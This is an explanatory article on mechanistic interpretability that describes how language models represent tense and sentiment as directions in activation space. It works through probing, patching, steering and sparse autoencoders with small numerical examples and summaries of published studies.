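# How language models represent tense, sentiment and other high-level linguistic concepts

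## What are tense and sentiment, and how can a network of numbers hold them?

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. Developers train it only on that task, without giving it a grammar, a dictionary or a list of favourable words. Yet researchers who record the numbers inside the network as it processes a sentence can often tell from them whether the sentence is in the past tense and whether its writer approves of the subject. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain the computations inside trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches: reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts and try to work out what each part does, and concept-based interpretability,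 in which they start with a human concept and look for whatever corresponds to it inside the network. Most research on tense and sentiment is concept-based.

### Tense, aspect and sentiment

Tense is the grammatical marking of when an event happens relative to the moment of speech. "She walked home" is past, "she walks home" is present, and "she will walk home" is traditionally counted as future. Aspect is the grammatical marking of how an event unfolds over time. "She was walking home" presents the walk as ongoing (the progressive), and "she had walked home" presents it as completed (the perfect). Both sentences are in the past tense, but "she is walking" and "she has walked" have the same aspects in the present tense, so tense and aspect vary independently.

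Tense is a property of a verb's form, and that form does not always match the time of the event. Huddleston (1995), in *The Case Against a Future Tense in English*, lists three uses of the English past form. In "They arrived yesterday", it marks past time. In "Max said he loved her", it follows the past form of "said", and Max may well still love her. In "If you started tomorrow, you'd have enough time", the event is in the future, and the past form marks it as unlikely or imagined. A program that equated "-ed" with past time would get the third example wrong.

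Huddleston's main claim is that English has only two tenses, past and present. He groups "will" with "can", "may" and "must" as modal auxiliaries, which express meanings such as possibility, permission and necessity. A crucial step in his argument is that "would" is the past form of "will", just as "could" is the past form of "can". If "will" has its own present and past forms, it is an odd candidate for a third tense. *Will* (2010) defends treating "will" as a future marker. It acknowledges that most grammarians reject this view, but argues that their reasons are weak and explains the sense of willingness in "will" as a relic of an older meaning. Datasets for testing language models commonly label sentences as past, present or future without addressing the dispute. A classifier that picks out the "future" sentences may therefore be detecting a tense, a modal verb, or just the word "will".

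Sentiment is whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable attitude. Psychologists call the underlying positive-to-negative dimension of emotion "valence". In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) describes how Charles Osgood measured meaning in the 1950s by asking people to place concepts such as "dictator" on scales between opposites such as "kind" and "cruel". Three dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the answers, and one of them, which is close to valence, ran from good to bad.

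A single word usually marks tense. The verb in "they cut the rope" could be past or present, but a nearby "yesterday" shows that it is past. Sentiment can depend on a whole passage. "The first hour tested my patience, but I left the cinema wanting to see it again" is favourable, though no single word makes it so, and "not bad at all" is favourable even though its most emotive word is "bad". A network that tracks sentiment has to combine evidence from many places and revise its estimate as the text goes on.

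### How a transformer turns text into numbers

Almost all modern language models use a design called the transformer. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up each token in a learned table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use for experiments.

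That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers updates the stream in two steps. First, attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, combines information from them weighted by relevance, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Then the feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a large table of learned weights, suppresses the negative results, and uses the rest to compute another addition to the stream. The intermediate numbers in this step are the layer's neurons. Here, an activation means the whole list of numbers the model has computed for one token at one layer.

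After the last layer, the model compares the last token's final vector with a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. In the text "Yesterday she walked to the station and", an attention head can carry information from "Yesterday" or "walked" to the position of "and", where the final vector must give "bought" a higher logit than "buys".

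Training sets the numbers in the learned tables, which are called parameters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how researchers start with random values for billions or even trillions of them. After each attempt to predict a word, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely, and training repeats this trillions of times. Researchers can then inspect every parameter, record every activation, and overwrite either, but these complete data don't by themselves explain how the network works.

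### A concept as a direction

The leading idea about how activations hold concepts is geometric. A list of three numbers describes an arrow from the origin to a point in ordinary space, and a list of 768 numbers describes an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one. The dot product measures how far an activation points along a direction. We calculate it by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

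Suppose a model had only three numbers per token, and suppose its direction for favourable sentiment were (0.6, 0.8, 0). Let the activation at the end of a friendly review be (2, 1, 3), and at the end of a hostile one (−1, −3, 1). The dot products are:

- friendly review: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2
- hostile review: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−3) + 0 × 1 = −3

The sign of the dot product separates the two reviews, and its size measures how strong the sentiment is. Adding a multiple of the same direction to an activation changes its sentiment. For example, adding five times the direction, which is (3, 4, 0), to the hostile review's activation gives (2, 1, 1). Its dot product with the sentiment direction is then 2, the same as for the friendly review. The third number does not change, so if the model represented tense along the direction (0, 0, 1), the edit would reverse the sentiment without changing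 the tense. This requires the two directions to be at right angles, which is not guaranteed in real models.

The linear representation hypothesis is that real models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a model represents this way. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the hypothesis has two core claims. A model represents several concepts together by adding their vectors, and it represents the intensity of a concept by the length of its vector. The architecture of these models gives one reason to expect this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which popularized the hypothesis, points out that a typical layer begins with a linear step, which is a set of dot products. The next layer can therefore detect a concept stored as a direction in a single step, whereas a nonlinear representation would take several.

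*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. For example, language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, where Sunday leads back to Monday, and no single direction can capture this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, but grants that directions approximate many features well over a useful range.

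The weak version has the opposite defect. Lee and colleagues object that no experiment can refute it, because its defenders can always say that the failed case was not among the "some". They propose testing one claim at a time and specifying the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data for each. Their survey includes a case where the result depended on the choice of feature. Researchers trained a small transformer on move records from the board game Othello, then used linear classifiers to try to recover the board from its activations. The classifiers reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when they had to tell black pieces from white, but 99 per cent when they had to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The model represented the board as a set of directions, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Researchers looking for "the future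 tense" or "positive sentiment" similarly risk testing for a category slightly different from the one the model uses.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Early interpretability researchers looked for a simpler scheme in which each concept has its own neuron, but they mostly found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

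*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two explanations. One is that the directions of the concepts do not line up with the neurons. In the three-number example, sentiment used the first two numbers in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8, so neither number was "the sentiment neuron", and another concept could have used the same two numbers in a different proportion. Two such directions can still be at right angles. The model then loses nothing, and the concepts seem mixed only to someone who looks at one neuron at a time.

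The other explanation is superposition: the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues give an example in which three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, represent three features. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative numbers to zero, a common step in neural networks, removes the two false readings, so the model recovers three features from two numbers without error. But if all three features are present with equal strength, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present. Individual neurons also mix the features. If the first direction lies along the horizontal axis, the activation of the neuron for that axis rises with the first feature and falls with the other two.

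Superposition therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one text. Language seems to meet this condition, since most passages are not about dogs, tax law and Othello at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), who list positive sentiment as an example of a feature, proved how wide a layer must be to store a given number of features. Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are present at a time. A layer can store them all, and dot products can recover each one to within a fixed error, if its width is proportional to k² × log m. The width cannot be much smaller than this. Because it grows with the logarithm of m, doubling the width for a fixed k squares the number of features that their construction can store.

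This proof shows what is possible, but trained models may behave differently. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or just useful in practice. The hypothesis has still shaped the field's tools, especially the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The practical lesson is to look for tense and sentiment among directions, and to treat a single neuron that represents either one as a lucky special case.

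### Why predicting text rewards tracking these concepts

Training penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose half the reviews in a collection end with "highly recommended" and half with "very disappointed". A model that keeps no record of the reviewer's attitude can do no better than give each ending 50 per cent, for a penalty of one bit every time. A model whose activation records the attitude might give the right ending 95 per cent, for a penalty of 0.07 bits. The training algorithm favours parameters that reduce the penalty in this way. Recording tense reduces it by less each time but more often, because a story that begins in the past tense tends to stay there, and a single record of the tense improves the prediction of every later verb.

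This explains why a model would keep track of such concepts, but not why it would store them as directions. One clue comes from a 2025 finding by Merullo and colleagues, described in the survey by Lee and colleagues. Models represent a relation between two words linearly when the words often occur together in the training data, as a country and its capital do, and tend not to when the words rarely occur together, as with a company and its chief executive. Whether frequency is the cause is still an open question. If it is, tense and sentiment are good candidates for being stored as directions, because they appear in so much of what people write.

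### Word vectors and the sentiment neuron

The first well-known evidence for directions came before the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained small networks to predict words from their neighbours, an idea that goes back to the linguist J. R. Firth's slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". The networks learned one vector for each word, and the differences between vectors carried meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen".

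Verb forms followed the same pattern. Millière notes that the step from "walk" to "walked" is parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam". The two past forms have little spelling in common, so the network must have learned the parallel from the contexts in which the words occur. This parallel was an early sign of a past-tense direction.

Later tests weakened the result. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75 per cent of the problems on an early analogy test but fewer than 30 per cent on BATS, a larger benchmark from 2016. Word vectors are also limited because each word has the same vector wherever it occurs. The "started" in Huddleston's "If you started tomorrow" has the same vector as the "started" in "she started yesterday", and the two meanings of "they cut the rope" are indistinguishable. Nor can word vectors represent sentiment that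 emerges over a whole passage, unless one averages them, which discards the word order.

A network that processes running text does not have this limit. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained one at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews. It was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. It processed the text one character code (byte) at a time and kept a single running state of 4,096 numbers. Its only task was to predict the next byte, and it never received labels for whether a review was favourable. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

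The three researchers then ran labelled sentences through the finished network and fitted a simple classifier to the 4,096 numbers in its final state for each sentence. On the two-way version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was right 91.8 per cent of the time. The previous record, by a combination of 30 models, was 90.2 per cent. The classifier needed only a few hundred labelled examples to overtake all earlier results.

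This suggested that most of the 4,096 numbers were irrelevant to the task, and when the researchers looked at their classifier's weights, one unit stood out. Its values after film reviews from the IMDB website formed two clearly separate clusters, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable. A threshold on this one number classified 92.30 per cent of the IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent using all 4,096 numbers, so this unit held nearly all the information about sentiment that the network retained.

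Radford and colleagues also overwrote the unit's value, holding it at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. At +1, the network wrote "Best hammock ever!" and similar praise. At −1, it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, such as "Great little item", and the researchers suspected that this came from the training data, in which five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one. The paper prints ten random samples and gives no success rate. This is thin evidence by later standards, but it showed that the number affects what the network writes, which no classifier could have shown.

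The unit was less impressive on text unlike its training data. On a large set of Yelp reviews, which are about businesses and often discuss things like hospitality and atmosphere, the full set of numbers reached 95.22 per cent accuracy, while a linear classifier that used only the 500,000 most frequent short phrases reached 95.64.

Radford and colleagues did not know why sentiment was concentrated in a single unit. They thought a likely reason was that sentiment is very useful for predicting a review. They also suspected that the design of their network played a part, because it updates its state by multiplying each number separately, which may lead it to store a concept in one number. Geometrically, the sentiment neuron is also a direction, with a 1 in one place and a 0 in the other 4,095, and overwriting its value moves the state along that direction.

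## How do researchers find a concept in a model and show that the model uses it?

The OpenAI researchers who discovered the sentiment neuron both read its value and overwrote it. Later methods either read activations or change them. Reading activations can show that they carry information about a concept, but researchers have to change them and observe the output to show that the model uses this information.

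Suppose researchers want to find tense in a transformer. They write pairs of sentences that differ only in tense, and record the activation at the last word, where the model has to choose the form of the next verb. To keep the arithmetic small, let an activation have just two numbers:

| Sentence | Activation | Likely next verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She smiled and | (3, 6) | waved |
| She smiles and | (1, 6) | waves |
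| The engine stalled and | (1, 0) | stopped |
| The engine stalls and | (−1, 0) | stops |

In this invented example, the past tense adds 2 to the first number. A human subject also adds 2 to the first number, and adds 6 to the second. A first number of 1 could therefore come from either a human subject in the present tense or a machine subject in the past tense.

### Five ways to find a direction

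Each method below takes a set of recorded activations and returns a direction. Here x is an activation, and μ_past and μ_pres are the average activations of the past-tense and present-tense sentences.

A linear probe is a classifier that takes one dot product and turns it into a probability:

P(past) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + c))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant c to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The direction is w divided by its length. In the example, w points along (3, −1). The dot product with (3, −1) is 3 for both past sentences and −3 for both present ones, because the negative weight on the second number corrects for the subject.

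The difference of means is simpler:

d = μ_past − μ_pres = (2, 3) − (0, 3) = (2, 0)

This vector is exactly what the past tense adds to an activation, but it is a worse classifier than the probe. The present-tense "She smiles and" and the past-tense "The engine stalled and" both have a dot product of 2 with it, so the dot product can't distinguish their tenses.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the difference of means for other variation:

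d = Σ⁻¹(μ_past − μ_pres)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together among sentences of the same tense. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which sentences differ for other reasons. In the example, LDA also arrives at (3, −1). (Four sentences are too few for Σ to have an inverse, so one first has to add a tiny constant to its diagonal.)

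The last two methods use no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction in which the activations vary most. If x̄ is the average of all the activations, PCA chooses the unit vector a that maximises

Σ (a·(x − x̄))²

where Σ now means a sum over the sentences. K-means with two clusters splits the activations into two groups so that the squared distances to each group's average add up to as little as possible. The direction is the difference between the two averages, c₁ − c₂. In the example, PCA gives (0.35, 0.94) and k-means gives (0.32, 0.95). Both have found the difference between people and machines, which is larger than the difference between tenses.

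*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of PCA in this field to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman used it to follow the state of a small recurrent network from word to word. PCA works best when the concept being studied accounts for most of the variation in the data, so researchers often generate their sentences from a template. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for film reviews in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), and all five of their methods, some using labels and some not, found similar directions.

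The example also shows that the best direction for reading a concept, here (3, −1), can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activation, here (1, 0). This difference matters when researchers change activations.

### The first probes for tense

Tense was one of the first concepts researchers looked for with probes. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, studied recurrent networks that translated English into French or German. One half of each network compressed the English sentence into a vector of 1,000 numbers, and the other half generated the translation from that vector. The researchers trained a linear probe on the vectors of 9,000 sentences to tell past from non-past. When they tested it on 1,000 more sentences, it classified about 95 per cent of them correctly. A probe that used only ten well-chosen numbers from each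 vector was almost as accurate.

They ran the same test on networks that only had to reproduce the English sentence. The probe did hardly better than always choosing the more common tense. Yet these networks copied their input almost perfectly, so the vector must have contained the tense in a form the linear probe could not read. The researchers pointed out that one could recover the tense by decoding the vector back into English and parsing the sentence. A failed probe therefore does not show that the information is missing.

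Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) set a harder test in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. They labelled sentences from novels by the tense of the main verb, using 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for testing. No target verb form appeared in both sets, so a probe would gain nothing by memorising that "smiled" is past. Probes on networks trained to translate still scored between 88 and 91 per cent, with chance at 50.

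The baselines make this result less impressive. The best untrained network, with random weights, scored 89.2 per cent, and averaging ready-made word vectors, with no network at all, scored 89.1. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to the test sentences, 95.2 per cent of which have a main verb in the same tense as most of their verbs. Word vectors already carry tense, as the parallel between "walked" and "swam" suggested, so their average reflects the tense of most of the verbs. A probe on a trained network might be detecting this majority tense rather than anything the network computed about the main clause.

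An automatic parser produced the labels, and only 85 per cent of them were right in the 200 sentences that one of the researchers checked by hand. If that estimate is accurate, a score of 90 per cent includes some agreement with the parser's mistakes.

### Did the model know, or did the probe learn?

A probe is a trained classifier, so a powerful one can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, using part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, the probe can only succeed by recognising each word and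 memorising its tag. A control task for tense might put "smiled" and "stalls" in class A and "smiles" and "stalled" in class B.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5, because it was much better at memorising the random tags. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units gave 97.2 per cent accuracy on real tags and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular technique for constraining probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

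Selectivity can also differ when accuracy is almost the same. The linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained network, but the selectivities were 31.4 and 20.6. This difference suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words, so the similar accuracies don't show that ELMo's layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

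Critics accepted the need for a baseline but disputed the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the task is too unlike language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe, since the activations also help by revealing which word the model is processing. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects both the final accuracy and the effort of extracting the information.

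I think the general idea, that the control should allow the probe the same shortcut as the real task, is sound even if the original method is not.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict whether transplanting an activation from a written-out chain of reasoning will help the model solve a task. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

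Controls of this kind address whether the information is in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Millière cites experiments in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed a grammatical property from a model's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became. Removing a property that a probe could read very accurately sometimes had little effect on the predictions.

### Changing the activations

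To see how interventions work, suppose the later layers of the example model compute a score from the activation (x₁, x₂):

logit of the past form − logit of the present form = 3x₁ − x₂

The score is 3 after both past sentences and −3 after both present ones. A score of 3 means the model favours the past form by about 95 to 5.

**Activation patching** replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. Researchers run the model on "She smiled and", save the activation (3, 6), and insert it in place of (1, 6) while the model processes "She smiles and". The score goes from −3 to 3, and the model now prefers "waved". Repeating this for every layer and token shows where tense affects the output. But a patch carries over every difference between the two sentences, so its effect can be attributed to tense only if they differ in nothing else.

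Directional patching narrows this down to one direction. If b is the sentence that the model is processing, s is the sentence that supplies the new value, and a is a unit vector, the new activation is

x_new = x_b + (a·x_s − a·x_b) a

Only the component along a changes. With the difference of means, (1, 6) becomes (3, 6) and the score rises from −3 to 3. With the probe's direction, it becomes (2.8, 5.4) and the score also rises to 3. With the k-means direction, it becomes (1.2, 6.6) and the score stays at −3, even though this direction accounts for most of the variation in the data.

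**Ablation** removes a direction by subtracting the activation's projection onto it:

x_new = x − (a·x) a

Ablating the probe's direction turns (3, 6) into (2.1, 6.3) and (1, 6) into (1.9, 5.7). Both now have a score of 0, so the model no longer favors either form. Researchers can also ablate a whole component, such as an attention head, by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. Ablation tests whether the model's behavior depends on that direction or component. It can miss a direction that the model uses if another part of the network holds a copy of the information.

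**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction while the model generates text:

x_new = x + αa

Adding (2, 0) to every present-tense activation in the example turns it into its past-tense partner. Steering needs no second sentence, but the researcher has to choose the strength α.

**Distributed alignment search** (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses directional patching to find the direction in the first place. It starts with a random direction and adjusts it step by step, leaving the model's own parameters alone, to minimise

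−Σ log p(y_s | b, s)

where y_s is the next word that fits sentence s, and p is the model's probability for it after the patch. In the example, DAS settles on roughly (0.99, −0.16) and raises the score from −3 to 3.16. None of the four real sentences has a score that high. DAS selects whatever changes the output most, which need not be exactly what the model normally uses.

**Attribution patching** is a shortcut for large searches. Ordinary patching takes a separate run for each component, and a model may have thousands. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, describe the approximation, where m is the output that the researchers care about:

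estimated effect = (gradient of m at x_clean) · (x_patch − x_clean)

The gradient measures how fast m changes as each number in the activation changes. Two forward runs and one backward run give estimates for every component at once. These estimates are first-order, so they assume that the slope stays constant. For the score in the example, the estimate is (3, −1) · (2, 0) = 6, which is exact. But if m is the probability of the past form, the slope is shallow at the start, and the estimated rise is 0.27 when the true rise is 0.91. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore used a version that takes more compute and averages the slope over several points along the way.

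### Which method finds the directions that matter?

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared these methods on 29 grammatical tasks and on Pythia, a family of models that all learned from the same data. In one task, the model has to continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method received 400 training examples and returned a direction. The researchers then patched along that direction and measured the effect on 100 new examples with the log odds-ratio:

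log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) × p_new(y_s | b, s) / p_new(y_b | b, s) ]

Here y_b is the word that fits the original sentence, and p_new is the probability after the patch. A log odds-ratio of zero means the patch had no effect. In the tense example, a patch that moves the score from −3 to 3 has a log odds-ratio of 6.

DAS has an advantage in this contest, because it trains on the very output that the test measures. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted the idea of control tasks. They replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she", and subtracted the effect that each method achieved there. These are the averages for the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters:

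| Method | Effect | Effect after subtracting the control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| K-means | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but only about a quarter of it remained after correcting for the control. DAS could make the model choose between "dog" and "give" almost as easily as between the right words, and it found effects even in an untrained model. After the correction, the plain linear probe scored higher in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

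LDA's poor result is surprising, since it classified the tense example perfectly. A plausible reason is that LDA favours directions in which activations barely vary. Such a direction can detect a concept very well, but swapping values along it hardly changes the activation.

The same experiments showed that the relevant information moves from word to word across the layers. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" makes "any" a possible continuation. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, the information about the negation passed through "that" in the early layers, then the auxiliary verb, then the main verb. A direction that affects the model's output at one word and layer may therefore have no effect at another.

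### A feature that every layer carries and only some layers use

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, ran an experiment that makes an especially clear distinction between a model containing information about a concept and using it. They studied BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" has to agree with "skater", although "officers" is closer. To choose the right verb form by following English grammar, a model has to detect that the verb is outside the relative clause "that the officers love".

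The AlterRep method first trains a series of linear classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The researchers used eight classifiers, whose directions are all at right angles to each other. The training sentences used only past-tense verbs, such as "liked", which have the same form with singular and plural subjects, so the classifiers could not pick up singular and plural by accident.

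The method then splits an activation h into a part h_N that contains none of the eight directions and a part along each direction w. It builds two altered versions:

- inside the clause: h_N + α Σ |w·h| w
- outside the clause: h_N − α Σ |w·h| w

The absolute values force all eight classifiers to give the same answer, whatever they gave before. The strength α was 4.

The researchers hid the verb, altered the activation at its position in one layer, and compared BERT's probabilities for "is" and "are". When they marked the verb as inside the clause, the probability of the wrong form rose by up to 14 percentage points. When they marked it as outside, that probability fell by at most 2 points, but it had started at only 8 per cent. In the sentences BERT had originally got wrong, it fell by up to 16 points.

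These effects appeared only in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8 of 12, even though the probes had been accurate in every layer. Someone relying only on the probes would have concluded that all twelve layers were equally important.

Two further checks support the interpretation. Altering eight random directions did not produce the predicted pattern, and the intervention had little effect when the nouns were both singular or both plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly, so BERT represents something common to all of them. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that the model might still use the information in layers where the intervention had no effect, because the rest of the network is nonlinear and might use it in a way that a linear edit does not reach.

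### Sparse autoencoders

All these experiments start with a concept that someone has chosen. A sparse autoencoder starts with the activations alone and learns thousands of directions at once. It rewrites each activation as

x = b + Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a dictionary entry, a vector of length one that stays the same for every text. The number fᵢ(x) is the strength of that entry in this activation, and is usually zero. The term b is the same for all activations, and ε(x) is the error, the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

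Each of the four activations in the tense example is the sum of b and multiples of two entries. Here b is (−1, 0), the activation of "The engine stalls and". One entry is (1, 0), with strength 2 in the past tense and 0 in the present. The other is (0.32, 0.95), with strength 6.3 for people and 0 for machines. The activation of "She smiled and" is then (−1, 0) + 2 × (1, 0) + 6.3 × (0.32, 0.95), which equals (3, 6) apart from rounding.

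Many other dictionaries would reconstruct the four activations equally well, so training also has to reward sparsity. The original version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|

where x̂ is the reconstruction without the error, and λ sets the price of using an entry. Over the four sentences, the strengths in the dictionary above add up to 16.6. If the entries were simply the two axes, they would add up to 20, so the penalty favours the dictionary that separates tense from subject. It also has a cost, because it pushes down the strengths of entries that belong in the sum. Brinkmann and colleagues used a later design that decides separately which entries to use and how strong they are. They trained it on activations from 250 million tokens, and checked it by putting the reconstructions back into the model and measuring how much its predictions suffered.

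Entries come without names, so researchers label an entry by looking at the texts in which it is strongest and guessing what they have in common. Brinkmann and colleagues inspected a selection by hand and found entries that respond to past-tense verbs in several languages. The strongest examples alone can be misleading, because an entry that responds most to past-tense verbs might also respond, more weakly, to storytelling in general. To avoid this problem when labelling their sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues divided its whole range of values into 20 equal bands, drew 20 tokens from each, and had GPT-4 classify them.

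Even a good label for a sparse autoencoder entry describes only when the entry is active. To learn what the entry does, researchers have to ablate it or set it to a different value, as with any other direction. They also can't assume that each entry holds exactly one concept, because sparse autoencoders sometimes split a concept across several entries or merge several concepts into one.

### How far an intervention can be trusted

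Millière lists three conditions for saying that a pattern of activation represents a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, the system must use that information to succeed at a task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the feature. A probe can establish only the first. Ablation can test the second. If removing the tense direction leaves the model unable to choose between "waved" and "waves", the model was relying on that direction. To test the third, researchers can look for sentences where the model picks the wrong form, check whether the direction has the wrong value there, and correct it. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues did this for singular and plural in 2018, and the corrections made their model more accurate.

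Patching and steering show that a change along a direction is enough to change the output, but not that the direction represents only tense. This is why the unaffected sentences in the AlterRep experiment matter as much as the affected ones. Each result also applies to a particular trained model. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a component shows that the model needs it at that stage of training, but not whether the model gained the ability because the component formed.

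Interventions can mislead researchers by pushing activations outside their normal range. In the tense example, the first number never exceeds 3. Steering with (10, 0) would turn (1, 6) into (11, 6), a value the later layers never received in training. If the output then changes, this may reveal little about how the model normally processes tense. Brinkmann and colleagues deliberately set some entries well above or below the values they had observed, and AlterRep made the relative-clause part of each activation four times its usual size, although other strengths gave similar results. Tigges and colleagues were wary of this problem when they steered with their sentiment direction, but they were somewhat reassured because the output changed smoothly as they increased the strength and because the results agreed with those from patching.

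Patching is safer in this respect because it takes its values from real sentences, but patching along a single direction can still create combinations that never occur. Patching along the probe's direction changed (1, 6) to (2.8, 5.4). Both numbers are within the normal range, but the second number is always 0 or 6 in the example's sentences.

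## How does a model work out the sentiment of a passage?

Tigges and colleagues (2023) give the fullest answer so far. They applied nearly all the methods just described to small GPT-2 and Pythia models. They found a direction for sentiment, changed the models' predictions by patching along it, and traced the attention heads that carry sentiment from emotive words to the end of a text. They also found that the models store the sentiment of a passage on tokens that express no sentiment themselves, such as commas. Later studies have tested parts of this account on other models and tasks, with mixed results.

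### A direction from 55 adjectives

The researchers used a template to generate short film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb are either both positive or both negative, so the next word should be something like "great" or "terrible" accordingly. They used 55 adjectives to find the sentiment direction and kept 30 others, along with the verbs, for testing.

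Their five methods were DAS, a linear probe, the difference of means, k-means and PCA. They compared the resulting directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the similarities ranged from 0.73, between DAS and k-means, to 0.99, between the probe and the difference of means. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the methods had found noisy versions of a single direction. Still, a similarity of 0.73 is an angle of about 43 degrees, so two of these directions can behave quite differently in an experiment.

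GPT-4's labels for tokens from ordinary web text largely matched the sentiment directions. Among the most extreme 0.1 per cent of tokens at either end, agreement ranged from 78 per cent for the direction found with k-means to 89 per cent for the one found with the probe. Most tokens in the middle of the range were neutral. The researchers made only a cursory check of GPT-4's labels by hand.

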